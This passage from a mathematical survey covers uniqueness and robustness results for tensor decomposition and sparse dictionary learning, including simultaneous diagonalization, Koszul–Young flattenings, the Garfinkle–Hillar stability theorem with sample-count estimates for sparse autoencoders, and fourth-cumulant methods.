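4. Pair the vectors with equal eigenvalues, so (1, 0) goes with (1, 2), and (1, 1) goes with (1, 0).
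5. Solve a linear system for the concentrations.

To see why this works, let A and B have the spectra as columns, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices of the concentrations in the two mixtures. Then M₁ = AD₁Bᵀ and M₂ = AD₂Bᵀ, so B cancels from the product:

M₂M₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the concentrations.

If the tensor has more than two slices, the algorithm forms two random weighted sums of them and proceeds in the same way. If r is smaller than n, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. The algorithm succeeds on exact data whenever A and B each have linearly independent columns and no two columns of C are parallel. The eigenvectors are then unique up to scaling, which proves that the decomposition is unique.

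Noise in the data can change the eigenvectors substantially when two eigenvalues are close. If the second mixture contains 3 and 3 − δ units, M₂M₁⁻¹ has rows (3, −δ) and (0, 3 − δ). An error of δ in the upper right entry makes this matrix diagonal and changes the second eigenvector from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The error must therefore be well below the gap between the eigenvalues.

In the robust theorem in Vijayaraghavan's chapter, the columns of C are scaled to length one, and δ is the smallest distance between any two of them. The tolerated error is ε times the size of T, divided by a polynomial in the dimensions, 1/δ, and the ratios of largest to smallest singular value for A and B. Because M₂M₁⁻¹ is not symmetric, a small error could in principle leave it without a full set of eigenvectors, but gaps between the eigenvalues prevent this.

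When r ≤ n, the random shifts make A and B satisfy these conditions with high probability, and the ratios of singular values are at most a polynomial in n divided by ρ. The algorithm therefore recovers smoothed third-order tensors up to rank n but no higher, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent.

### Grouping the indices of a higher-order tensor

Simultaneous diagonalization can decompose fifth-order tensors of higher rank. If the terms are a ⊗ b ⊗ c ⊗ d ⊗ e, we can treat the first two indices as one index with n² values, and the next two as another. This gives an n² × n² × n tensor whose terms have the factors a ⊗ b, c ⊗ d and e. The method applies if the r products a_i ⊗ b_i are linearly independent and the r products c_i ⊗ d_i are too. These products have n² coordinates, so far more than n of them can be independent. For a tensor of order ℓ, each of the two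 large groups contains ⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋ indices, which gives the rank limit in the theorem.

An adversary can still make the products dependent. In the plane, take e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), f₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and f₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Then

e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ = f₁ ⊗ f₁ + f₂ ⊗ f₂,

because both sides equal the identity matrix. In n dimensions, two orthonormal bases give 2n dependent products in the same way, even though the space has n² dimensions.

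Changing the second f₂ in f₂ ⊗ f₂ slightly, to f₂ + t·f₁, removes the linear dependence. The other three products span the symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, and the changed product is no longer symmetric. Its distance from their span is t/√2, about 0.7 times the size of the shift.

### Why shifted products stay independent

The general statement concerns products of m vectors, one from each of m shifted n × r factor matrices. If r ≤ (1 − δ)n^m, the n^m × r matrix of these products has smallest singular value at least

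c(ρ/n)^m,

except with probability at most r·exp(−c′δn). The constants c and c′ depend only on m.

The proof treats the columns one at a time. If every column is at least distance h from the span of the others, the smallest singular value is at least h/√r. For m = 2, let W be the space of n × n matrices orthogonal to every column except x ⊗ y. W has dimension at least δn² and does not depend on the noise in x and y. It is enough to find a matrix M in W of moderate norm for which |xᵀMy| is not tiny.

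With a single M, the probability that xᵀMy is below t shrinks only like a power of t, which is not enough. The proof therefore uses many matrices, arranged so that each adds fresh randomness.

The idea is easier to see for a single shifted vector x and a fixed s-dimensional space W. By Gaussian elimination, we can choose vectors v₁, …, v_s in W and distinct positions i₁, …, i_s so that v_j has entry 1 at position i_j, all later vectors are zero there, and no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. We compute the inner products in the order v_s·x, v_{s−1}·x, …, v₁·x. The noise in coordinate i_j of x does not affect any inner product computed before v_j·x. Whatever those earlier results were, |v_j·x| is at most a small constant times ρ/√n with probability at most 1/2. The probability that all s inner products are that small is therefore at most 2^(−s).

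For x ⊗ y, the proof uses this argument twice. It finds about δn matrices in W for each of about δn different rows. The noise in y ensures that, for each of these rows, some vector My has a sizeable entry in that row. The noise in x then ensures that xᵀMy is sizeable for at least one of the matrices. Each stage fails with probability exponentially small in δn.

### Shared noise and even orders

Grouping wastes an index when the order is even. At order 4, two of the groups have only one index each, so the method recovers no more terms than it does at order 3. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling*, removed this loss for symmetric tensors. Their algorithm recovers up to cn^ℓ terms from a tensor of order 2ℓ, where c depends only on ℓ, while grouping recovers only about n^(ℓ−1). At order 4, this raises the limit from about n terms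 to a constant multiple of n².

The algorithm generalizes a method of Jean-François Cardoso, known as FOOBI. For a sum of terms a_i ⊗ a_i ⊗ a_i ⊗ a_i, it arranges the entries in an n² × n² matrix, whose column space is the span of the rank-one matrices a_i a_iᵀ. The task is then to find those matrices among all their combinations

X = Σ α_i a_i a_iᵀ.

X has rank one exactly when it is nonzero and all its 2 × 2 minors vanish. Each minor is quadratic in the α's, but the terms with α_i² cancel because a_i a_iᵀ already has rank one. Collecting the minors into a vector therefore gives a sum of vectors w_ij with coefficients α_iα_j, one for each pair i < j. If the w_ij are linearly independent and X has rank one, every product α_iα_j must be zero, so only one α can be nonzero. The matrices a_i a_iᵀ are then the only rank-one matrices in the space, up to scaling.

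Tolerating noise requires the w_ij to be far from linearly dependent. The bound for shifted products does not apply directly, because it requires each column to have its own noise, but each a_i affects r − 1 of the w_ij. Even the simpler product a_i ⊗ a_i uses the same noise twice. The 2018 paper handles both cases by decoupling, which reduces them to products with independent noise.

Cardoso's method builds its equations from individual eigenvectors of the n² × n² matrix. When eigenvalues are close, a small error in the tensor can completely change their eigenvectors. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that the solution stays close to the true one even when the resulting equations are quite different.

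Later tools cover more complicated forms of shared noise. A standard way to bound the smallest singular value of a matrix M is to check that Mα is not small for any α in a fine grid of unit vectors. If M has n²/4 columns, the grid needs about exp(n²/4) points, but the probability of failure at one point may be as large as exp(−n), so summing these probabilities gives no useful bound. Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis*, use the fact that when α has many large entries, Mα combines the noise of many columns, which makes failure much less likely. They build the grid in stages, so that vectors with few large entries need only a small number of points.

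The paper's main theorem concerns the sums u_i ⊗ u_j + u_j ⊗ u_i formed from m shifted vectors u_i, where m is at most a small fraction of n. After a fixed projection whose rank is a constant fraction of the dimension, these sums remain linearly independent, with an inverse-polynomial smallest singular value, except with probability exponentially small in n. One application is a polynomial-time test which certifies that a shifted subspace of matrices contains nothing close to a rank-one matrix. An earlier version had an error in its proof. The corrected version still proves the main theorem and supports this test, but withdraws a claim about decomposing sums of cubes of quadratic polynomials.

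### An unstable algorithm with a polynomial guarantee

A pencil is a pair of matrices such as M₁ and M₂, and a pencil-based algorithm reduces a tensor to such a pair. Beltrán and colleagues prove that every pencil-based algorithm is unstable on some open set of rank-r tensors when n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ n₃ > r + 1. On such a set, the algorithm can magnify rounding errors far more than expected from the tensor's condition number.

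The algorithm loses accuracy when it discards most of the slices. Suppose two of the third factors are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.001, 1), which are about 45 degrees apart. If the algorithm keeps only the first two slices, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), which are nearly parallel. The two-slice tensor can therefore be ill conditioned even when the full tensor is well conditioned. Later steps cannot restore the lost separation, even if each uses a numerically stable routine.

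The instability theorem is compatible with the smoothed guarantee, even though simultaneous diagonalization is pencil-based, because the instability theorem fixes the algorithm first and then finds tensors that are bad for it. In the smoothed theorem, the algorithm draws its random weights after the tensor is fixed. Some tensors are bad for each choice of weights, but for any given tensor that meets the conditions, most choices keep the eigenvalues at least an inverse-polynomial distance apart.

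The two results also set different standards, since the smoothed theorem allows any polynomial loss of accuracy, which a numerical analyst may call instability. With 100 terms, random weights typically bring some pair of third factors within an angle of order 1/100², or 0.0001, so the method can lose about four digits. That is tolerable in double-precision arithmetic, which carries about 16 digits, but not for measurements accurate to three digits. For random decompositions, Beltrán and colleagues expect a loss of a few digits.

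They report that a slight extension of their proof shows that the grouped method is also unstable if the third group contains a single index, as in the fifth-order example.

### Third-order tensors beyond rank n

In 2020, Vijayaraghavan listed finding any polynomial-time algorithm in the smoothed model for third-order tensors of rank (1 + ε)n as an open problem. Researchers have since made progress for generic factors and exact data. Kothari and colleagues describe two algorithms: one that handles n + s terms in time exponential in s, and a 2024 algorithm by Pascal Koiran that reaches 4n/3 terms using only four slices. Their own algorithm reaches (2 − ε)n terms for any fixed ε > 0, if n is large enough.

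Their method arranges the slices in a larger matrix called a Koszul–Young flattening. In the smallest interesting case, which goes back to Strassen, three slices T₁, T₂ and T₃ form a 3n × 3n matrix with the block rows

(0, T₃, −T₂), (−T₃, 0, T₁) and (T₂, −T₁, 0).

For a single term a ⊗ b ⊗ c, the slices are a(1)bcᵀ, a(2)bcᵀ and a(3)bcᵀ. The large matrix is the Kronecker product of bcᵀ with a 3 × 3 matrix that, up to sign, takes the cross product of a vector with (a(1), a(2), a(3)). The cross product of a vector with itself is zero, so this 3 × 3 matrix has rank 2. Each term therefore adds 2 to the rank of the large matrix, and because that matrix has size 3n, at most 3n/2 terms can do so.

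With 2p + 1 slices, the same pattern gives a matrix of size C(2p+1, p)·n, to which each term contributes rank C(2p, p), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from m. Dividing the two gives room for

(2 − 1/(p + 1))n

terms, which is 1.5n for p = 1 and 1.9n for p = 9. The hard part is to prove that generic terms use this room without overlapping.

The algorithm recovers the factors by intersecting the column space of the large matrix with a fixed subspace. For generic factors, the intersection is the span of r rank-one matrices, each the outer product of b_i with the first p + 1 entries of a_i. The algorithm extracts these matrices from their span, the same kind of task as in Cardoso's method. It then finds the c_i by repeating the process with the second and third indices exchanged, pairs them with the b_i by comparing entries of a_i, and solves a linear system for the rest.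 Along the way, it can certify that the decomposition is unique.

So far the theorem matters more for theory than for practice. Its rank limit for n × n × n tensors is 2n(1 − 4/q) − q³/4, where q ≥ 18 is the number of slices. This exceeds n only when n is above about 2,600, and the large matrix then has more than 100 million rows. The algorithm may work at smaller sizes, since the constants in the proof may not be optimal.

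Kothari and colleagues assume exact data and leave the effect of noise to future work. They note that a robust version would probably need a robust way to extract rank-one matrices from a subspace. The 2024 test covers only the case where the subspace contains no rank-one matrices. The 2018 algorithm extracts them robustly, but for symmetric products of shifted vectors, whereas the matrices here are (p + 1) × n.

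The table compares results for n × n × n tensors. The row for the robust Kruskal theorem uses the earlier estimate for smoothed factors.

| Factors | Result | Largest rank, roughly | Polynomial time? | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Uniqueness from dimension counts | n²/3 | No algorithm known | No bound |
| Generic | Simultaneous diagonalization | n | Yes | Bound depends on the factors |
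| Generic | Koiran | 4n/3 | Yes | Exact data assumed |
| Generic | Kothari and colleagues | (2 − ε)n | Yes | Not yet analysed |
| Smoothed | Simultaneous diagonalization | n | Yes | Inverse-polynomial error allowed |
| Smoothed | Robust Kruskal theorem | 3(1 − δ)n/2 | No, exponential search | Inverse-polynomial error allowed |
| Random | Sum-of-squares and related methods | n^1.5, up to logarithms | Yes | Larger errors allowed in some settings |

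### Why generic factors may be harder than random ones

The algorithms for random factors look for unit vectors x, y and z that maximize the sum of T(i, j, k)x(i)y(j)z(k) over all entries. If the factors are nearly orthogonal, each rank-one term contributes almost nothing to this sum at the other terms' factors, so the maxima lie close to the true factors. Many of these algorithms use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. Among these, sum-of-squares methods also tolerate much larger errors than simultaneous diagonalization does.

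The strategy fails for smoothed factors. An adversary can choose vectors that overlap heavily, and a small perturbation leaves most of that overlap in place, so the maxima need not be near any factor.

Kothari and colleagues also give evidence that better flattenings will not close the gap. The number of terms can be read directly from the rank of a flattening only if each term adds the same amount to that rank. They prove that flattenings of the Koszul–Young type can have this property only up to rank 2n, so their algorithm is nearly the best of its type. For any matrix whose entries are linear in the entries of T, the limit is 6n + 2. If the entries are polynomials of degree d, a similar property can hold only up to a constant times n, where the constant depends on d. For fixed d, all these limits grow linearly in n, so they fall far below n^1.5 when n is large.

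This is why they suspect generic factors are fundamentally harder than random ones at order 3. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because it rules out only one family of methods, not all polynomial-time algorithms. Koiran's approach is outside that family, but it also seems to have a natural limit at 2n terms. At order 4 there is no comparable gap, since algorithms for generic factors already handle a constant times n² terms, which is probably the limit for random factors too.

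### When real factors behave like shifted ones

The noise in the smoothed model represents irregularities in the process that produced the factors, such as small differences between the spectra of related compounds. Nobody adds it, and analysts usually could not add it afterwards, because changing the data is different from changing the parameters behind them. Adding noise to samples from a mixture of Gaussians, for example, widens the clusters but does not move their means.

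Vijayaraghavan notes that many of the results also hold for non-Gaussian noise, provided that it does not concentrate too much probability in a small region. Having noise in many independent directions matters more, because the proof uses fresh randomness from about δn coordinates. Suppose that instruments record each spectrum at 1,000 wavelengths, but every spectrum is a combination of the same five smooth curves. Natural variation then moves the spectra in only five directions. Products of two spectra lie in a space of dimension 25 rather than a million, so at most 25 of them can be linearly independent, however many wavelengths the instruments record.

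Results for statistical models also depend on having enough dimensions. Vijayaraghavan reports that, in the smoothed model, mixtures of k spherical Gaussians in at least k^η dimensions can be learned in polynomial time from polynomially many samples, for any fixed η > 0. The exponent of the polynomial grows like 1/η. For hidden Markov models whose observations have dimension only polylogarithmic in the number of states, Bhaskara and colleagues cite a proof that no polynomial number of samples is enough, even when the observation matrix is random.

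The model also fails when an exact rule links the factors. Such a rule can come from a physical law, a shared component, or a manufacturer that always sells two dyes in the same ratio.

Users can check the conditions for simultaneous diagonalization instead of assuming that the factors were perturbed. These conditions involve the singular values of the factor matrices and the distances between the scaled third factors, which users can compute from the estimated factors. If the estimates satisfy the conditions, the robust theorem applies with the estimates in place of the true factors. Any other r terms whose sum is close enough to the sum of the estimated terms must then be close to the estimated terms themselves. This check is quick, whereas checking robust Kruskal rank involves every set of k columns. The diagonalization check is conclusive only if the tolerance in the theorem is larger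 than the distance between sums that fit the data equally well.

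## Uniqueness and noise stability of sparse dictionaries

Dictionary learning estimates A and X from a single data matrix, Y = AX, so there is no third index to remove the ambiguity between them. Sparsity in X must remove it instead, which is possible only if the data contain enough different combinations of A's columns. A general theorem for noisy data covers almost every dictionary, but it requires about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ data points when A has 4,096 columns and each column of X has 40 nonzero entries.

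### How sparsity isolates single columns

Suppose a dictionary has four independent columns in four dimensions, and every code has two nonzero entries. Data points with support {1, 2} lie in the plane spanned by a₁ and a₂, and those with support {1, 3} lie in the plane spanned by a₁ and a₃. Enough points make it possible to identify both planes. The planes meet in the line through a₁, so the data determine a₁ up to scaling, even if no data point is a multiple of a₁.

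In general, data points that share a support of k columns span a k-dimensional subspace. If several supports have just one column in common, their subspaces should meet in the line through that column. But in three dimensions, the planes spanned by columns {1, 2} and {3, 4} also meet in a line that usually contains no column. The spark condition prevents this by requiring every 2k columns to be linearly independent, so that the subspaces of two supports share only the span of their common columns.

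The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, which is one more than the Kruskal rank (unless all the columns are independent). *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that k-sparse codes are unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. If two different k-sparse codes give the same data point, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and is therefore a linear dependence among at most 2k columns.

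This guarantee covers only sparse coding. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, uses the spark condition in the same way. Dictionary learning also needs varied data.

Varied data can still fail to determine a unique dictionary. Take two dictionaries of three columns in three dimensions, with k = 2. Each pair of columns spans a plane, so each dictionary gives three planes. Every plane of the first crosses every plane of the second in a line. Suppose the data are nine points, one on each of these nine lines. Both dictionaries then fit all the points exactly with two nonzero entries per code. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, use this example to refute a published theorem that three points on each plane are enough, provided any two of them are independent. Three random points on each plane would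 give a unique dictionary with probability one, so the example again shows the difference between generic and specific identifiability. Adding a tenth point on one of the first dictionary's planes, away from the nine lines, also restores uniqueness.

### Exact uniqueness theorems

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved uniqueness from k + 1 data points on each of the C(m, k) possible supports, where m is the number of columns. They also assumed that any alternative dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that its codes are similarly well spread. Cohen and Gillis object that the theorem's non-degeneracy condition essentially assumes uniqueness. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the alternative dictionary, which only needs m columns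 and k-sparse codes. They constructed one set of k·C(m, k)² codes that guarantees uniqueness for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. If the dictionary is fixed first and the codes are random, k + 1 codes per support are enough with probability one.

In their proof for the fixed set of codes, each support S has k·C(m, k) data points, any k of which are linearly independent. The rival dictionary's codes have only C(m, k) possible supports, so at least k of these points must share a rival support S′. Those k points span the subspace of S and lie in the subspace of S′, so the two subspaces are equal. This matches every subspace spanned by k columns of the true dictionary with one spanned by k columns of the rival. Intersecting pairs of these subspaces matches the spans of k − 1 columns, then k − 2, and so on down to single columns.

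### Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem

Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, extended this argument to noisy data and reduced the number of supports that must occur. Let A be the true dictionary, with m columns, and let B be a rival with m′ columns. The theorem assumes that there is a family H of supports, each with k columns, such that:

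1. Every column belongs to the same number r of supports in H, and the r supports that contain a given column have nothing else in common.
2. For any two supports in H, the columns in their union are linearly independent.
3. For each support in H, the data include more than (k − 1)·C(m′, k) codes with that support, and any k of these codes are linearly independent.

A family of this kind can be small. If we arrange the m columns in a circle and take every run of k consecutive columns, we get m supports with r = k. If m = k², we can instead arrange the columns in a k × k grid and take its rows and columns, which gives only 2k supports with r = 2.

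To state the conclusion, let L_s(M) be the smallest singular value of any s columns of a matrix M, divided by √s. Suppose the rival fits every data point Ax to within ε, using k-sparse codes, and that

ε < L₂(A)/C₁,

where C₁ is a constant explained below. Then m′ is at least m. If m′ = m, we can reorder and rescale the columns of B so that each lies within C₁ε of the corresponding column of A. The error is therefore linear in the noise. (If the measured data are within η of Ax and the rival fits the measurements to within η, then ε = 2η.)

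The constant is

C₁ = (r + 1) · max |a_j| / ((1 − ξ) · min L_k(Y_S)).

Here Y_S is the matrix of the data points with support S, and the minimum is over the supports in H. So L_k(Y_S) measures the worst-conditioned set of k data points with support S. The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the angles between the subspaces of groups of r + 1 supports. It approaches 1 when those subspaces nearly share directions beyond the ones they have in common.

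Both factors in the denominator come from steps in the proof. As in the exact case, k data points with support S must share a rival support S′. With noise, the subspaces of S and S′ can differ, but by at most ε/L_k(Y_S). This bound grows as the k points approach linear dependence, because nearly dependent points determine a subspace poorly. The proof then intersects all the subspaces that contain a given column. As in the robust version of Kruskal's theorem, this step loses accuracy only once. A point's distance to the intersection is at most 1/(1 − ξ) times the sum of its distances to the subspaces.

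The theorem can cover a dictionary that fails the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give the example of the five standard basis vectors in five dimensions together with v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅, arranged in a circle with k = 2. The four vectors e₁, e₃, e₅ and v are dependent, so the spark condition fails, but no two neighbouring pairs contain all four. The theorem therefore covers the dictionary. Yet the point (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) equals both e₁ + e₃ and v − e₅, so its code is ambiguous. For the codes, the theorem adds the spark condition and requires ε < L_{2k}(A)/C₁. The summed absolute error in a code x is then at most

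ε(1 + C₁|x|₁)/(L_{2k}(A) − C₁ε),

where |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

A second theorem drops the requirement that every alternative code be k-sparse. It covers any dictionary and codes that fit the noisy data with the fewest nonzero entries in total, but it needs even more data points per support.

### When the dictionary's size is overestimated

Someone who learns a dictionary rarely knows its true size. If m′ exceeds m, the theorem guarantees only that

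m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true columns appear in the rival, up to an error of C₁ε. If this number is not positive, it guarantees nothing.

The formula comes from counting how often columns appear in supports. The true supports contain mr column memberships in total, and the matched rival supports contain as many. No rival column can belong to more than r of these supports, because no r + 1 true supports have a column in common. A rival column that belongs to exactly r of them must match a true column. The rival's m′ columns can hold up to m′(r − 1) memberships without any column reaching r, so extra columns can reduce the number of forced matches. At least mr − m′(r − 1) rival columns must reach r and therefore match true columns.

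The guarantee therefore depends heavily on r. With 4,096 columns arranged in a circle and k = 40, each extra column in a rival dictionary reduces the guaranteed number of true columns by 39, so with 105 extra columns the theorem guarantees only one. With the same columns in a 64 × 64 grid and k = 64, each extra column reduces the number by only one, so a rival with 6,144 columns must contain at least half of the true ones. A rival dictionary may contain far more of the true columns than these minimums.

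### Almost every dictionary is "stable"

Garfinkle and Hillar call a k-sparse representation stable if, for every desired accuracy in the columns and codes, there is some ε > 0 such that every k-sparse representation of the same size that fits the data to within ε recovers them to that accuracy. They prove that almost every dictionary and set of codes has this property if the data have at least 2k dimensions and each support in a suitable family has enough codes. Under these conditions, the representation is stable with probability one if the entries of the dictionary and the nonzero entries of the codes are drawn independently from continuous distributions.

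The proof is algebraic. For each set of 2k columns, the sum of the squared 2k × 2k minors is zero exactly when those columns are linearly dependent. The product of these sums over all sets of 2k columns is a polynomial that is zero exactly when the spark condition fails. A similar polynomial in the dictionary and the codes together covers the theorem's other conditions. Neither polynomial is identically zero, so each vanishes only on a set of measure zero.

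The definition of "stable" only requires ε to be positive, so this result falls short of the robust guarantee that generic identifiability of tensors also lacks. The theorem gives a formula for ε with C₁ in the denominator. C₁ is almost always finite but can be arbitrarily large, which makes ε arbitrarily small.

For k = 1, let the dictionary consist of two unit vectors at an angle θ, and let the data be those two vectors. The representation is stable for every θ between 0 and 90 degrees. We can take C₁ = 1, so the theorem covers errors below L₂(A) = sin(θ/2). When the error equals sin(θ/2), a single column halfway between the two vectors fits both, and the second column of the alternative dictionary can be anything. If θ is a millionth of a radian, an error of half a millionth is enough to make a column unrecoverable. So "stable" here is closer to a generic statement than to polynomial identifiability,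 because the error the theorem allows goes to zero with θ.

### The number of samples

For supports arranged in a circle, the theorem needs

N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

data points. Take m = 4,096 and k = 40, which are plausible values for a small sparse autoencoder. Then C(4096, 40) is about 3.2 × 10⁹⁶, and multiplying by 39 and by 4,096 gives

N ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰¹.

This is far more data than anyone will ever collect, and almost all of the number comes from the counting step in the proof. The data need to contain only 4,096 different supports, one for each starting point on the circle. The factor C(m, k) appears because the rival codes might use any of the C(m, k) possible supports. The proof has to guarantee that k points with the same true support also share a rival support, even if the points are spread as evenly as possible across the rival supports.

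If we know that the rival uses at most Q different supports, we can replace C(m, k) with Q. With Q = 4,096, N falls to about 650 million. Garfinkle and Hillar report simulations with small families of supports, in which the counting step nearly always succeeded once the number of samples passed a small fraction of the number that guarantees success. They leave open how many samples are necessary.

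The counting step also makes the theorem's tolerance extremely small, according to the following estimate, which is an original calculation from the formula for C₁. For each support, the theorem needs more than 10⁹⁸ data points in a 40-dimensional space. For any 38 of these points, the parts of the others orthogonal to those 38 all lie in one plane. Among 10⁹⁸ lines through the origin of a plane, at least two are within an angle of π/10⁹⁸ of each other. Some set of 40 data points is therefore linearly dependent to within about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸ times the length of the longest one. Since L_k(Y_S) depends on the worst set of k points, the tolerance L₂(A)/C₁ is less than 10⁻⁹⁹ times that length.

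Collecting more data cannot help, because it only adds more sets of 40 points and the proof must allow for the worst set. This is because the counting step does not identify which points share a rival support. With Q = 4,096, the same argument limits the tolerance to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ times the length of the longest data point, still very small for real measurements.

### Smaller counts under stronger assumptions

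Far fewer samples are enough if we assume more about the codes or about the rival.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that a square dictionary is unique given on the order of n log n data points, assuming that each entry of X is nonzero independently with a fixed probability and that the nonzero values are random. The result covers only alternative coefficient matrices in which no row has more nonzero entries than the fullest row of X. With random supports, some logarithmic factor is unavoidable because every dictionary column must appear in at least one data point.

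Cohen and Gillis also consider dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions, but without assuming randomness. For each of the R columns, their theorem requires more than R(R − 2)/(R − k) data points that do not use that column, and any R − 1 of these points must be linearly independent. If a fixed share of each code's entries, such as 10 percent, is zero, a number of data points proportional to R can be enough.

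However, very sparse codes cannot meet the independence requirement. For R = 768 and k = 40, the theorem needs 809 points that avoid a given column. Their 809 · 40 nonzero entries are spread over the other 767 columns, an average of about 42.2 per column. Some column therefore appears in at most 42 of the points, so at least 767 points avoid both columns. These points lie in the span of the remaining 766 columns, so they must be linearly dependent.

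Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, study overcomplete dictionaries with m columns in n dimensions and codes from a sparse Gaussian model. Their identifiability theorem requires a constant times (m²/n)·log(m²/n) data points. It covers only dictionaries that minimize a weighted sum of the absolute values of the code entries plus the logarithm of the dictionary's volume, not every dictionary that allows k-sparse codes.

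The table gives the counts for 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions with k = 40, except in the last row, where the dictionary is 768 × 768.

| Result | Main assumptions | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, any dictionary with the spark condition | Exact data, specially constructed codes | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Noise within the tolerance, 4,096 supports | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Hillar and Sommer, one fixed dictionary | Exact data, random codes on every support | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
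| Garfinkle and Hillar, restricted rival | Rival uses at most 4,096 supports | 6.5 × 10⁸ |
| Sun and Huang | Sparse Gaussian codes, specific objective | 220,000 times a constant |
| *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* | Exact data, random codes, square dictionary | 5,100 times a constant |

Noise also sets a lower limit on the number of samples needed. *DB-KSVD* (2025) cites a bound by Alexander Jung and colleagues for Gaussian codes and Gaussian noise, under which this number grows at least like m² divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. For 4,096 columns, m² is about 17 million, far below 10¹⁰¹. I expect the number actually needed to be much closer to the lower figure, though no theorem here proves that for arbitrary rivals.

 

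### Are the columns themselves too close to dependent?

The theorem could also fail in practice because some set of 2k columns is almost dependent. The tube bound grows with the degree of the bad set, and it gives no useful margin here because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 columns among 4,096. A union bound works much better. The following original calculation applies the earlier argument for robust Kruskal rank to dictionaries.

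Take a dictionary of 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions in the smoothed model, with shifts of typical size ρ. In any set of 80 columns, the part of one column orthogonal to the other 79 has 689 dimensions, each with its own noise. The probability that its squared length is below β · (689/768)ρ², for β < 1, is at most

(β·e^(1−β))^(689/2).

For β = 0.127, this is about 10⁻¹⁷⁸. With 80 choices of column in each set, there are about 5 × 10¹⁷¹ cases in all, so the probability that any case fails is below one in a million. If no case fails, every column is at least 0.337ρ from the span of any 79 others. Dividing by √80 shows that every set of 80 columns then has a smallest singular value of at least about 0.038ρ.

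The table repeats the calculation for denser codes, with the same failure probability.

| k | Columns per set | Dimensions left over | Guaranteed smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 689 | 0.038ρ |
| 100 | 200 | 569 | 0.009ρ |
| 200 | 400 | 369 | 0.0006ρ |
| 300 | 600 | 169 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ρ |
| 380 | 760 | 9 | 6 × 10⁻⁹⁹ρ |

The guarantee breaks down only when 2k is close to the dimension, as it is for Kruskal's condition at its highest rank. At k = 40, 2k is well below the dimension.

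This also limits the dictionary's part of C₁, which is everything except the factor 1/L_k(Y_S). With supports arranged in a circle, any 41 supports include two with no column in common, and the angle between their subspaces bounds ξ. If the adversary's columns have length at most one and ρ = 0.1, the dictionary's part is at most about 3 × 10⁸. This crude bound is already large for real data, but the factor 1/L_k(Y_S) is far larger, at least 2 × 10⁹⁸ for data points of length about one.

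At these sizes, the proven guarantee is unusable because the proof requires too many samples per support and needs the right supports to occur, not because of the spark condition. The calculation assumes that every column has its own noise in all 768 dimensions. A learned dictionary may instead contain near-duplicate columns, which can be detected only by measuring trained autoencoders.

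## Recovering a sparse dictionary in polynomial time

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires about 10¹⁰¹ data points because it assumes almost nothing about the codes. If the coefficients in x are independent random numbers, the fourth moments of the data form a tensor whose factors are the dictionary's columns, and a polynomial number of samples is enough. Independence fails when features tend to occur together. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) allows almost any pattern of supports if a small share of the samples have random supports.

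### From a dictionary to a tensor

Let y = Ax, where the coefficients x₁, …, x_m are independent and have mean zero. The average of y ⊗ y ⊗ y ⊗ y is the sum of

E[x_i x_j x_s x_t] a_i ⊗ a_j ⊗ a_s ⊗ a_t

over all choices of four columns. If one of the four differs from the other three, its coefficient averages to zero and the whole term vanishes. That leaves the terms a_i^⊗4, with weight E[x_i⁴], and mixed terms such as a_i ⊗ a_i ⊗ a_j ⊗ a_j, with weight E[x_i²]E[x_j²].

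The covariance matrix of the data, C = Σ E[x_i²] a_i a_iᵀ, supplies what we need to remove the mixed terms. There are three ways to split four indices into two pairs, and each gives a product of two entries of C. The sum of the three products contains every mixed term with exactly the right weight, and also 3E[x_i²]² a_i^⊗4 for each i. Subtracting it from the fourth moment gives the fourth cumulant

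K = Σ w_i a_i^⊗4, where w_i = E[x_i⁴] − 3E[x_i²]².

This is a standard result in independent component analysis, the study of linear mixtures of independent signals. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) states it for coefficients of variance one, and *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) gives the weights for any variance. A shorter derivation writes y as the sum of the independent vectors x_i a_i and uses the fact, proved in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024), that the cumulant of a sum of independent random vectors is the sum of their cumulants. Gaussian noise has a fourth cumulant of zero, so adding it to y leaves K unchanged.

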